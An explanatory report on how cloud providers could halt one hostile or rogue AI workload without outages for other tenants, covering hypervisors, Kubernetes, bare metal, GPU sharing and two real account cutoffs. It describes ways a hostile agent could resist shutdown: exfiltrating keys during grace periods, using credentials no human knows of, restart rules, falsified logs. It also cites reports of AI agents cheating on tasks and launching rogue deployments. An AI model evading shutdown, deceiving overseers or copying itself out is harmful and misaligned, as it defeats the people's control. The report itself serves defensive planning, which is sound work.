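# Halting one hostile AI workload in a shared cloud data center

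## What is a shared cloud, and how might a hostile AI run in one?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and networks over the internet. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centers full of machines and let customers use as much capacity as they pay for. Most customers share machines, so a hospital's booking system, an online shop and a student's experiment may run on one physical computer at the same time, and the same management software starts and stops all three. Each customer is called a tenant. A workload is a program or group of programs that a tenant runs, together with its data and network connections.

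In a shared cloud, an AI system is one more workload. It might be hostile because someone has set it to do harm, or because it has escaped the control of whoever deployed it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases because a misused system has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. The cloud provider's engineering problem is much the same in both cases. It must end the hostile workload while keeping every other customer's service running, which is called a selective halt. Any loss of service for a customer who was not the target is a collateral outage.

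### From a request to a running machine

Suppose a small firm wants one machine. It first opens an account, which is the provider's record of a tenant and links the tenant's machines, storage, permissions and bills. An employee, or a program with the firm's credentials, then requests a machine of a certain size from the control plane, the management systems the provider uses to create, change and stop resources. According to *Control planes and data planes*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the control plane then finds a physical host with enough room, allocates a network connection, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds the rules for which traffic may reach the machine.

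The machines that do the customers' work belong to the data plane. Control planes are more complicated, with many workflows and databases, and AWS considers them statistically more likely to fail. Because the two are separate, a machine that is already running can keep running when the software that started it fails. This helps an online shop stay open, but it also means a hostile AI can keep running after the provider has lost its usual means of stopping it.

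On the physical host, software called a hypervisor creates the virtual machine (VM) that the firm will use. It divides the computer's processor and memory among several VMs, keeps them apart and can stop each one. To the firm, its VM looks like a whole computer. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a design in which a separate card in each server is the only gateway between that server and the control plane. The card checks that every command comes from a component with permission to give it, logs the command, and passes instructions such as "start" and "stop" to the hypervisor. Customers' software runs on a different board, so a stop command reaches the hypervisor without passing through the tenant's programs or depending on them.

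According to AWS, the hypervisor isolates the VMs on one host from each other as though they were on separate hosts, and it sets a stopped VM's memory to zero before another tenant can use it. This setup favours a selective halt because the provider can end one VM and leave the others running. Ending the VM does not remove copies of the program saved elsewhere.

Many tenants divide their machines further into containers. A container is a packaged program that the operating system keeps apart from other programs. *Container runtimes* (2025), a lecture from Université Grenoble Alpes, compares a container to a group of ordinary processes with stronger isolation, and notes that all containers on a machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system. A VM instead has its own operating system, according to the documentation for OKD, a version of the container software Kubernetes.

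Large services may run thousands of containers, too many to place by hand, so they use an orchestrator, software that places, starts, moves, restarts and stops workloads. Kubernetes is the best known. One of its parts assigns containers to machines. Another, according to Red Hat's *Kubernetes overview*, runs on each machine and makes sure that the containers on its list have started and are still running. If an engineer kills a hostile container without changing that list, Kubernetes may soon start a new copy.

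A tenant can also pay not to share hardware. AWS's *Host and Instance Features* describes physical servers that AWS reserves for one customer, including bare metal machines, which can run without a hypervisor. Customers on these servers still depend on the provider's shared network and control plane. The largest AI models need far more than one server. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes clusters, or groups of linked computers, that contain thousands to tens of thousands of specialised AI chips.

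### Four ways for a hostile AI to be present

The most direct arrangement is to run the AI's model on rented AI chips. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are then in the memory of the provider's machines. Stopping the AI requires ending every VM that holds a working copy and keeping the tenant from starting new ones from saved weights. The copies may be in different buildings, since models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers, as Vox pointed out in January 2026. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train one, as Colgan and colleagues note. Providers can easily revoke an account's access to their hardware, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not cut off one particular model wherever it appears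 without looking directly at customers' code or data.

Sometimes only the agent software runs in the cloud. An AI agent is an ordinary program built around a model. It repeatedly sends the model a description of the situation, receives an instruction, carries it out and reports the result. The model may belong to a commercial AI company and run on that company's machines, while the agent occupies one cheap VM with no AI chip. The cloud provider can end the VM, or the AI company can revoke the key the agent uses to call the model. The agent might resume after either step. If it loses its VM, it can start again with another provider as long as its files and keys exist somewhere else. If it loses its model, it may hold a key to a different one. Colgan and colleagues say revoking credentials might fail for this reason, because the agent may have some that no human knows about. Stopping the model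 would work against this agent, but it would also cut off every other customer the model serves.

A hostile AI could also run inside accounts that it, or the people behind it, stole from legitimate customers. Halting a stolen account would stop the customer's own services along with the hostile program. To stop only the hostile program, the provider has to find and remove the machines, keys and permissions that the intruder added. Without the customer's help, the provider may struggle to tell these from the customer's own.

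Finally, the AI may run on its developer's own cluster. In 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, running themselves there without the company's knowledge or permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an AI might do this because training pushes models to be very aggressive about solving the problem they have been given, or appearing to have solved it, and extra computing power helps with both. METR's own tests support part of this explanation, since agents routinely tried to cheat on the hardest tasks. The developer has to stop the AI in this case, by ending one job among thousands of its own. If an outside cloud provider owns the cluster, it sees a large, trusted customer using its machines much as usual. The provider could act alone only by cutting off the developer's research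 and products along with the rogue job.

A real case might well mix these. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a data center. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship and supplies the firm with false logs. The developer of the original model cannot switch the agent off, because the licence gave it no control over the adapted system or the hardware. In this scenario the model runs only on the leased machines, so a provider could in principle stop it quickly. Whether the attack would then end depends on what the agent has left running in the organisations it gained access to.

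### Who else could lose service

The most obvious bystanders are the other users of the same hardware. They notice nothing if the provider can stop a single VM, but they lose service along with the target if it has to switch off the whole physical machine or a piece of network equipment that serves a row of machines.

Halting only the intended account does not protect the people who depend on it. A tenant may be a software company with thousands of customers, some of whom have never heard of the cloud provider, so suspending its account can shut down a clinic's booking system. Hijacked accounts are the worst case, because suspending an account does more harm when it is more useful to the public.

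Other customers might lose service because the provider misidentifies the hostile workload and halts theirs instead. Even if the halting mechanism works flawlessly, an innocent firm then has an outage while the AI keeps running in the same data center.

Everyone could also suffer if the control plane fails, either because a hurried halt breaks it or because the AI has got into it. Machines already running may continue for a while, but customers cannot start new machines or replace broken ones, and services that rely on doing so will begin to fail too.

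### Why selectivity matters

Whoever orders a halt will rarely be certain that the suspicion is right. Let *p* be the probability that the workload is hostile, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, *B* the loss to bystanders, and *T* the loss to the tenant if the tenant turns out to be innocent. On a simple reckoning of expected losses, the halt is worth ordering when

*pH* > *B* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

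which is to say when *p* is greater than (*B* + *T*)/(*H* + *T*). Put *H* at 100 and *T* at 1, in whatever unit one likes. If bystanders lose 1, a suspicion of about 2 percent is enough to justify the halt. If they lose 50, the person deciding ought to wait until the odds are roughly even, and the AI can use the delay to copy itself or do damage.

A firm that runs a dangerous AI, or a government that shelters one, has little reason to fear a threat to shut it down if doing so would also deprive the threatening side of half a country's online services. It might even deliberately run the AI in a cloud that hospitals and banks use. If halting the AI would do little harm to bystanders, placing it there no longer protects it, and the threat becomes credible.

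*H* counts only the harm that the halt prevents, and Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Even when a halt does little damage, a provider that halts workloads with an estimated 2 percent chance of being hostile will, if its estimates are sound, be halting innocent customers 98 times out of 100.

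In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers broader measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. One option is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would break into the systems where the rogue AI was running and remove it. Vermeer thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work than the alternatives, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI independent enough to succeed might not stay under human control.

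Another option is to shut down the internet, or large parts of it. Governments could try to make the main network operators withdraw the routes they announce to one another, disable the servers at the root of the domain name system (the internet's address book), or disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges, plus key groups of cables, would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Finance, public safety and industrial control systems would suffer at once. The AI might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain it, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet.

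The least selective option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear warheads detonated in space, which would damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation produces strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. The pulse would damage the power grid that everybody uses, but the walls of large data centers may shield the target machines inside. Other nuclear states might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

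Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, but says less destructive responses would likely be better where authorities can identify specific targets and don't need a global effect. Colgan and colleagues put cutting a data center's electricity last on their six-step ladder of responses, as the least precise and most costly, but even that would affect much less than an electromagnetic pulse over a continent. Stopping one VM would affect less still, but someone has to know which VM to stop.

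Collateral damage also matters in the argument about deterrence between states. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. The sabotage could range from covertly interfering with a training run to physically destroying a data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The parallel is loose because the core threat is not retaliation, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. A state that plans to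 strike first has to rely on what it can observe of a rival's project, and that uncertainty makes harm to bystanders a stronger reason not to act.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends, among other measures, building AI infrastructure far from population centers. Distance would protect residents from an attack on a data center, but it would not protect the tenants whose programs run inside, who may live on another continent and would still lose their service. To spare them, an attacker would have to stop one workload and leave the rest running, which covert interference with a single training run might achieve but a missile would not. The cloud provider is better placed to do this than either kind of attacker because it already holds the account records and runs the control plane and the hypervisors.

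## How does a provider stop one customer's workload?

How a provider stops a workload depends on whether it runs in a VM, in a container or on a whole rented server. Ending the running program is usually easier than keeping it stopped, because cloud services are designed to restart programs that fail and will also restart one that somebody stopped on purpose.

### Stopping a virtual machine

To end one VM on a server that also runs other customers' VMs, an engineer at the provider sends a terminate command through the control plane. On an AWS server, the command reaches the hypervisor through the Nitro Controller, the separate card described earlier. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the components of this system wait for commands and never start outbound communication.

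A hypervisor ends a VM in roughly three steps. It stops running the VM's virtual processors on the physical ones, detaches the VM's network connection and disks, and then releases and clears the VM's memory. Providers often signal the VM's operating system to shut down first and force the stop only if it does not shut down. A hostile program could ignore the signal or use the extra time, so an emergency halt should go straight to the forced stop. The program cannot block a forced stop, because the processor's hardware lets the hypervisor take back control whatever the program is doing.

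Detaching one VM leaves the others connected because each VM has its own share of the network and storage hardware. On AWS's servers, the cards that handle network and disk traffic appear to the main board as many smaller devices, which the hypervisor assigns to individual VMs. The cards also hold the keys that encrypt the traffic, and AWS says neither customers' programs nor its own staff can read them there.

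The neighbours' processors and memory are separate too. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a mid-sized VM with eight processor cores and 32 gibibytes of memory, which the hypervisor reserves for it alone for as long as it exists. Some hypervisors save space by merging identical pages of memory from different VMs, but AWS's does not, so ending one VM cannot remove a page that another is using. Cheaper "burstable" VMs may take turns on a core. The hypervisor clears the core's internal state whenever it switches to another customer, and ending one of these VMs leaves more processor time for the others.

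Since June 2026 AWS has had a mathematical proof for part of this arrangement. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Ali Saidi describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to VMs' memory and processor state. Engineers have proved that its code for starting, running and tearing down a VM prevents each VM's private data from being read or changed without authorisation, and never hits a runtime error. The proof assumes the hardware and the compiler work correctly. InfoQ (2026) reports that the servers with this component, which use AWS's Graviton5 processors, are the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation between VMs.

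A selective halt must leave the neighbouring VMs running. The proof that there are no runtime errors helps, because a crash in shared code while the hypervisor tears down one VM could bring down every VM on the server. But the proof covers only one component of the hypervisor.

AWS Lambda uses much smaller VMs. It runs customers' short programs, called functions, without the customers having to manage any machines. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the software AWS built so that many customers' functions could share hardware safely. According to The Morning Paper's detailed summary, also titled *Firecracker* (2020), each server runs hundreds or thousands of these "microVMs". Each has its own Firecracker process, and Firecracker has an interface for starting and stopping them. A wrapper confines each process to a restrictive sandbox. Firecracker also limits how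 much network and disk traffic a microVM can generate, because its designers did not trust the programs inside to limit their own traffic.

A provider can therefore remove one customer's function from among thousands on the same machine, but keeping it from restarting is harder. When a request arrives and no microVM is free to handle it, Lambda allocates a new one. A microVM starts in about a tenth of a second, and one server can create up to 150 per second, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). If the engineer kills the microVM without blocking the function, the next request may restart the program almost at once.

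### Stopping a container

Kubernetes runs containers in groups of one or more, called Pods. The project's current documentation, *Pod Lifecycle*, describes what happens when an engineer deletes a Pod. Kubernetes records a deadline, by default 30 seconds away, and the kubelet, a program on the Pod's machine, begins the shutdown. If the workload's author has attached a command to run before the containers stop, the kubelet runs it. Each container's main process then receives a TERM signal, which is a request to exit. At the deadline, any process still running receives a KILL signal, which it cannot catch or ignore.

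The delay is meant to let a well-behaved program finish a payment or save a file, but it also gives a hostile one 30 seconds' warning. In that time, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry about 37 gigabytes, which is too little for the weights of the largest models but far more than an agent needs to send its code, notes and keys elsewhere. The tenant also chooses the length of the delay and the command that runs before shutdown, so a hostile tenant could set the delay to an hour.

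An engineer can set the delay to zero and force the deletion. The kubelet still gives the containers a short time before killing them, but Kubernetes deletes the Pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that they have stopped. The documentation warns that the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely." Kubernetes also marks all the Pods on a machine as failed when the machine loses contact with the rest of the cluster, although some may still be running. In either case, somebody has to check the machine itself or stop it.

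Containers on one machine share a kernel, so they are less separated from each other than VMs are. Killing one container's processes still leaves the others running. The best evidence for this comes from Google. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the orchestrator that ran nearly all of Google's own software, mostly in containers without VMs. Half of the machines ran nine or more tasks at once, according to The Morning Paper's *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015). Linux features restricted each task's view of the file system and controlled its use of resources through a container.

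Borg routinely kills individual tasks on these crowded machines, sometimes to make room for more important work and sometimes because a task tried to use more memory than it requested. Tasks can ask for a warning before they are killed, and they got one about 80 percent of the time. In *Task Migration at Scale Using CRIU* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2018), Google engineers put the usual notice at one to five minutes.

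Verma and colleagues also measured how much tasks on the same machine slow each other down, by counting the processor cycles used per instruction in a sample of about 12,000 tasks over a week. Each extra task on a machine was associated with a 0.3 percent increase in the others' cycles per instruction. Removing a task should, if anything, make its neighbours very slightly faster.

However, Borg's users are Google's own developers, who write their programs to survive being killed and have no reason to resist it. Providers generally want a stronger barrier around outside customers' workloads. Google rents VMs to outside customers and runs those VMs as Borg tasks. The first version of AWS Lambda used containers to separate functions belonging to the same customer, but put different customers in different VMs.

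The provider can also stop a hostile container by stopping the VM it runs in. This may be the only way if the tenant installed the orchestrator and the provider has no access to it. The tenant loses everything else in that VM, including harmless programs, but other tenants are unaffected.

### Stopping a bare-metal server

*Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (All Things Distributed, 2020) explains that a customer's programs on a bare-metal server have direct access to the processor and memory. The provider therefore has no hypervisor through which it could take back the processors, but it can switch off the whole server without harming other customers, because none of them share the machine.

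A gentler option on AWS's bare-metal servers is to disconnect the server from the network and its disks while its processors are running. The provider can do this because that traffic still goes through the separate cards. The Nitro Security Chip controls the main processors' reset pins. When a server starts, the chip holds the processors in reset until the Nitro Controller has checked the firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system. AWS documents this as part of starting a server rather than as an emergency stop, but a processor held in reset cannot run anything. Cutting the power would also stop the workload, but the cards share the server's power supply, so the provider would lose its own controls on that machine.

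The Security Chip also prevents the main processors from rewriting the firmware. Without that protection, a hostile tenant might leave a program there that would survive the halt and run again when the next customer uses the machine.

The main drawback is that the provider can only stop everything on the server. Some customers rent bare metal to run their own hypervisor on it. VMware, for instance, runs its full software stack on AWS's bare-metal machines. If one VM on such a server is hostile, only the customer can stop it without stopping the others. Stopping a job is also more complicated on clusters of AI chips, where it may span many servers.

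### How a stopped workload comes back

Kubernetes restarts a container after any exit, even a normal one, unless the workload's author has chosen otherwise, so an engineer who keeps killing the process will only slow the workload down. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds before the first restart, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes. If the container runs for ten minutes without trouble, the delay resets to 10 seconds.

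Deleting the whole Pod may not help either. Most long-running services have a controller, a part of Kubernetes that keeps a set number of copies running. It will replace a missing Pod with a nearly identical one, perhaps on another machine. The controller stops counting the old Pod as soon as its shutdown begins, so the replacement may start during the 30 seconds the old Pod has to shut down, and two copies of the program may briefly run at once.

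VMs can come back in much the same way. A customer might set a scaling rule that keeps ten machines running, and the control plane will launch a new one whenever the number falls below ten. A scheduled job can start a program at three every morning even if nothing was running beforehand. A saved disk image lets anyone with permission start a new VM with the same software installed.

Credentials are probably the most serious problem because they still work when no copy of the program is left in the cloud. A person with a laptop, or an agent running at another provider, can use a valid key to order new machines, attach old disks and recreate the scaling rules. Temporary credentials can also keep working until they expire, even if the provider has deleted the key that produced them.

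A competently run online shop has restart rules, scaling rules, backups and several sets of keys so that it can survive the loss of any one machine. A hostile AI needs no special skill to benefit from the same features.

### A complete halt, step by step

Given these ways of coming back, a provider that wants to stop a workload for good should probably do the following, in this order:

1. Freeze the account's credentials and block new launches.
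2. Turn off the restart rules, scaling rules, scheduled jobs and anything else that starts programs automatically.
3. Cut the running machines off from the network.
4. Stop the machines.
5. Lock the disks, images and backups so that nobody can start from them, alter them or delete them.

The provider deals with the account's credentials first because whoever holds them can undo every other step. If an engineer takes four minutes to stop 40 VMs, a program with a valid key can request 40 more in another region in that time. Blocking launches for the whole account is safer than revoking keys one by one, since the engineer may not know about all of them.

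Even a block on the whole account can have gaps. Borg checks each new job against its owner's quota, the amount of computing that the owner may request, and immediately rejects the job if the quota is too small. Cutting the owner's quota to zero would still leave a gap because, according to Verma and colleagues, every user has unlimited quota at the lowest priority. Borg accepts these jobs, though they may wait a long time for room on a machine. A provider would want to find such exceptions before an emergency.

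Cutting a machine's network connection stops the AI on it from copying itself out, but if engineers haven't dealt with restarts first, the orchestrator may start another copy on a machine that is still connected. When a machine stops answering Borg's messages, for example, Borg marks it as down and starts its tasks on other machines. The old copies keep running until contact returns, and only then does Borg kill them.

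The provider can avoid part of this problem by blocking only the workload's own traffic and leaving the management connection alone. The workload might then fail the health checks that Borg and Kubernetes use to decide whether to restart a program, but its traffic would still be blocked after a restart on the same machine.

The provider should cut the workload's network access before stopping its machines, because stopping hundreds of machines takes time. Programs on the last machines may detect that the others are shutting down and use the remaining minutes to send out data or launch an attack. Without a network, they can still compute but cannot send the results anywhere. A 30-second shutdown warning also matters much less once the network is cut.

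The provider can preserve the disks once the machines have stopped and the disks' contents are final. Locking the disks earlier would achieve little, since a running program already has its code in memory, and it could spoil the evidence by making the program crash while writing a file. Until the machines stop, the earlier freeze on credentials protects the backups, because the program can no longer delete them through the control plane.

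A provider should sometimes break this order. If the AI is sending its weights to another country or interfering with a hospital's equipment, cutting the network at once may be worth the risk of a few replacement copies. If it is erasing its own disks, the provider may want to detach them first. With a prepared script, a provider could carry out the first three steps within seconds of each other, and the order would then matter mainly if one of them failed.

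The provider also has to confirm that the halt worked. Borg's central manager normally contacts each machine every few seconds, and 95 percent of the intervals are under ten seconds, so it should quickly detect that a task has ended. It also records every job submission, so an engineer could check for attempts to restart the workload.

### Pausing instead of terminating

A hypervisor can also pause a VM by taking away its processors and leaving its memory unchanged. The program stops at whatever instruction it had reached and can later continue from there.

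Pausing a workload preserves evidence in its memory that terminating it destroys. For an AI agent, this may include its instructions, the addresses of other copies, stolen passwords and the keys to encrypted files. Much of this may never have been written to disk, and a hostile program could have falsified the logs stored there.

Pausing is also easier to reverse if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, so a provider needs less evidence to pause a workload than to terminate it. Suppose the harm prevented is again 100 and the loss to bystanders is 1 in the earlier threshold, (*B* + *T*)/(*H* + *T*). If an innocent tenant would lose 20 from termination, the provider should be at least 17.5 percent sure the workload is hostile before terminating it. If the tenant would lose only 2 from an hour's pause, about 3 percent is enough to pause. A provider could reasonably pause on a weak suspicion and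 investigate before deciding whether to terminate.

A provider can pause containers in a more portable way. *Task Migration at Google Using CRIU*, from the Linux Plumbers Conference, describes how Google moves a running task between machines. The CRIU tool encrypts the task's memory and other state and writes them to Google's storage system, and Borg then starts the task on another machine from that saved state. Programs that were communicating with the task usually reconnect automatically. Keeping the saved state on the original machine first was slow and could double the memory needed, so the engineers switched to streaming it out. They also list handling time as a challenge, presumably because the clock can appear to jump when a frozen program resumes.

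The same method could save a suspect workload to storage instead of moving it to a new machine. But the saved state would be a working copy of the hostile AI, and anyone with permission to restore it could restart it. The provider would have to guard it at least as carefully as the locked disks. Pausing a VM in place has a different drawback, since the VM keeps occupying its processors and memory.

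The provider may be unable to read the memory it saves. Saidi writes that even AWS's most privileged operators have no access to customers' workloads, so investigators might need the tenant's cooperation, which a hostile tenant will not give. That makes the saved memory less useful as evidence, but pausing still makes sense when the provider might have the wrong workload. Termination is better if the provider is fairly sure it has the right one and doubts that it can keep the saved copy safe.

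### Two customers cut off

Two recent cases, one accidental and one deliberate, give some idea of how precisely a large provider can remove one customer's services.

In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. A private cloud here is a set of VMs and supporting software that Google runs for a single customer. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), staff had set it up in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank, so the system gave it a fixed term of one year. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud automatically. UniSuper got no warning because no customer had requested the deletion.

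UniSuper (2024) said in a joint statement with Google Cloud that the recovery involved hundreds of VMs, databases and applications. The outage had already lasted a week when the statement appeared, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*. The companies said in the statement that the deletion reached both "geographies" where UniSuper kept duplicates, but Google wrote in a later review that it occurred in two zones of a single region.

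Google says that no other customer was affected, and that UniSuper's other private clouds and its backups in Google's storage service survived. The control plane had removed hundreds of UniSuper's machines without human supervision and left other customers' machines running. This is fairly strong evidence that a selective halt is technically feasible, although the incident was not harmless to the fund's members.

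The UniSuper deletion is much weaker evidence about a workload that resists. Nobody at UniSuper knew the deletion was coming, so nobody tried to evade it. Google's usual safeguards include advance notice to the customer and a period in which deleted resources are recoverable, and both would help a hostile tenant. Staff from UniSuper and Google also rebuilt the system over several days, using backups in Google's storage and others that the fund kept with a different company. A hostile AI would not have Google's full support, as UniSuper did, but a deletion that leaves usable backups and working credentials is still only a temporary halt.

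On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review on August 15. On September 25, it announced that it had disabled services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith told employees that the disabled services were specific subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region.

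Smith mentions no disruption to any other Azure customer. Microsoft cut off only some of one ministry's services, which was narrower than suspending its account. It did so without looking at the ministry's data. The reviewers relied instead on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which included evidence of how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

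Microsoft told the ministry about its decision and discussed it with officials there, so this was closer to ending a contract than to stopping a hostile program. The unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to the Guardian's reporting as reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and intelligence sources said that it planned to transfer the data to AWS. Microsoft's announcement came seven weeks after that article, and disabling the subscriptions could not bring back any data the customer had already moved elsewhere.

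## Can one workload be stopped on shared AI chips?

UniSuper's services ran on ordinary VMs, which a hypervisor can isolate from each other almost completely. AI models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once, and some ways of sharing a GPU isolate tenants much less well. NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs, supports several sharing methods, and whether halting one workload harms other tenants depends largely on which method the provider has chosen.

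### Renting whole chips

A typical AI server has eight GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, joins them through chips called NVSwitches. If one tenant rents all eight, the provider can shut down the VM or the whole server in the usual way without affecting other tenants.

The provider can also split the eight GPUs among several tenants' VMs. The NVSwitches then carry every tenant's traffic, and Fabric Manager, a program running in the provider's own VM, divides the GPUs into partitions. To remove one tenant, the hypervisor shuts down the tenant's VM, deactivates its partition through Fabric Manager, and resets the GPUs if the shutdown has not already done so (NVIDIA, 2025). None of these steps changes another tenant's partition.

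The shared parts can still fail. The guide lists 20 NVSwitch errors that are always fatal to the whole system and require the operator to shut down every tenant's partition. Most are internal hardware faults, which an orderly halt should not cause. If Fabric Manager's VM crashes, the tenants' VMs keep running, but the provider cannot deactivate a partition until it restarts that VM. Because the restart disturbs all the active partitions, the provider should probably shut down the hostile VM at once and leave the rest of the cleanup until the other tenants have moved.

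According to NVIDIA's manual for its GPU management tool, an engineer who resets a GPU older than the 2020 Ampere generation must also reset every GPU linked to it. From Ampere onwards, the engineer can reset one GPU by itself, although on Ampere servers with NVSwitches this works only while Fabric Manager is running. Other makers' chips may behave differently. According to AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems*, which programs a reset affects depends on the driver and the platform, and hiding a GPU from a program does not change which GPUs reset together.

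Even on recent chips, NVIDIA does not guarantee that resetting a GPU will work and does not recommend it in production. If the GPU is still unhealthy after a reset, the next step is to switch the server off and on, which would interrupt every tenant on it. But the hostile program has stopped by then, because a GPU cannot be reset while a program is using it. The provider can therefore leave the faulty GPU idle and restart the server when the other tenants are ready.

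### Dividing one chip

Many programs are too small to need a whole GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one chip in hardware into up to seven parts, called instances. According to NVIDIA's MIG user guide (2025), each instance has its own processors and its own path through the memory system, including separate cache and memory controllers. On a 40-gigabyte A100, the smallest instance gets a seventh of the processors and 5 gigabytes of memory.

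An error in one instance does not reach the others, so a provider can kill the program in one and leave six other tenants running. It can then delete the empty instance without restarting the chip. Recent GPUs can combine MIG with confidential computing, which limits what the provider can read, but the provider can still stop an instance.

MIG has two weaknesses as a barrier. If the GPU needs a reset, the engineer must first stop every program on it, so up to six innocent tenants lose service. A provider can also subdivide an instance into smaller "compute instances", which share memory. Providers should therefore give each tenant a full instance. Programs in MIG mode cannot exchange data directly with other GPUs, so MIG is unsuitable for the largest models. A hostile AI on a MIG instance would therefore more likely be a small model or a helper program.

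Time-slicing is a software method of sharing a GPU in which programs take turns using the whole chip. According to NVIDIA, each program's GPU context (the set of resources it uses on the chip) has its own address space and some fault isolation, so killing one program should normally leave the others running. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* describes time-slicing as sharing "without isolation", which may overstate the danger of an ordinary halt. However, the programs share the same pool of memory, and a hardware fault that requires a reset interrupts all of them.

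The riskiest arrangement is NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* explains that MPS runs several containers' work on one GPU at the same time instead of in turns. The programs, called clients, send their work through one MPS server. If one client causes a fatal fault, every client on the affected GPUs must exit before the server accepts new work.

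NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives an example with three GPUs and four clients. Client A uses GPU 0, B uses GPUs 0 and 1, C uses GPU 1, and D uses GPU 2. If A causes a fatal fault, A, B and C all have to exit, and only D keeps running. C has to exit even though it shares no GPU with A, because both share one with B.

Halting a workload carelessly can do similar damage. NVIDIA warns that killing a client with an ordinary signal while it has work on the GPU may cause hangs or corruption, and that the operator must then restart the server and all its clients. Kubernetes uses these signals to stop containers, so an engineer who deletes a hostile Pod in the usual way could take down every container on the same GPU.

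NVIDIA provides a safer command, `terminate_client`, which ends one client's GPU work without harming the others, even if the client is busy. The server accepts no new clients while it cleans up, but NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Guide* says those already connected are unaffected. The command does not kill the client's process, which can keep running on the server's ordinary processor. A hostile agent might use this time to send files elsewhere, so the engineer should kill the process as soon as the command has finished, by which point it is safe to do so.

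The engineer first has to identify the client to stop, which is difficult because monitoring tools attribute all the clients' GPU activity to the MPS server. NVIDIA recommends MPS only for processes that cooperate as parts of a single application. If the provider follows this advice, a botched halt damages only the hostile tenant's own programs. A provider that uses MPS to run unrelated tenants on one GPU loses much of its ability to halt them separately.

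### Separating tenants in a cluster

Large models need many servers, and the provider relies on the network between them to keep tenants apart. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes how this works on two kinds of network. On InfiniBand, a fast network for exchanging data between servers, management software assigns a partition key to each tenant's ports, and only machines that share a key can communicate. On the ordinary Ethernet network, each tenant has its own routing table, held on a separate network processor in each server. Filters also keep tenants' traffic out of the provider's management networks.

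These divisions let the provider cut off one tenant by changing that tenant's keys or routes, without unplugging a switch that other tenants use.

NVIDIA's largest racks connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, and a provider can divide them among tenants so that each GPU communicates only with others in its partition. But NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* warns that changing partitions disrupts workloads, and tells operators to schedule a maintenance window and pause users' work. In its example, an engineer splits a rack into two groups of 36 GPUs and then has to reset the GPUs or reboot their servers. A provider should therefore set up the partitions before tenants arrive. In an emergency, it should leave them unchanged and stop the servers in the hostile tenant's partition. NVLink partitions also don't separate tenants on the other networks or in storage.

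If the hostile workload is a training run, the provider may not have to reach every server quickly. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) explains that GPUs in a large training job work in lockstep. Each GPU processes its share of the data, then all of them combine their results before any can start the next step. Stopping one server therefore stalls the rest of the job, at least until the tenant's recovery software replaces the server and resumes from the last saved state. Copies of a finished model can each answer requests without the others, so stopping one does not stop the rest.

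### Many customers on one model

A commercial AI company usually serves many customers from one copy of a model. These customers don't have their own VMs or GPU instances, so none of the barriers between tenants can separate them. A hostile agent using the model this way is one stream of requests among many.

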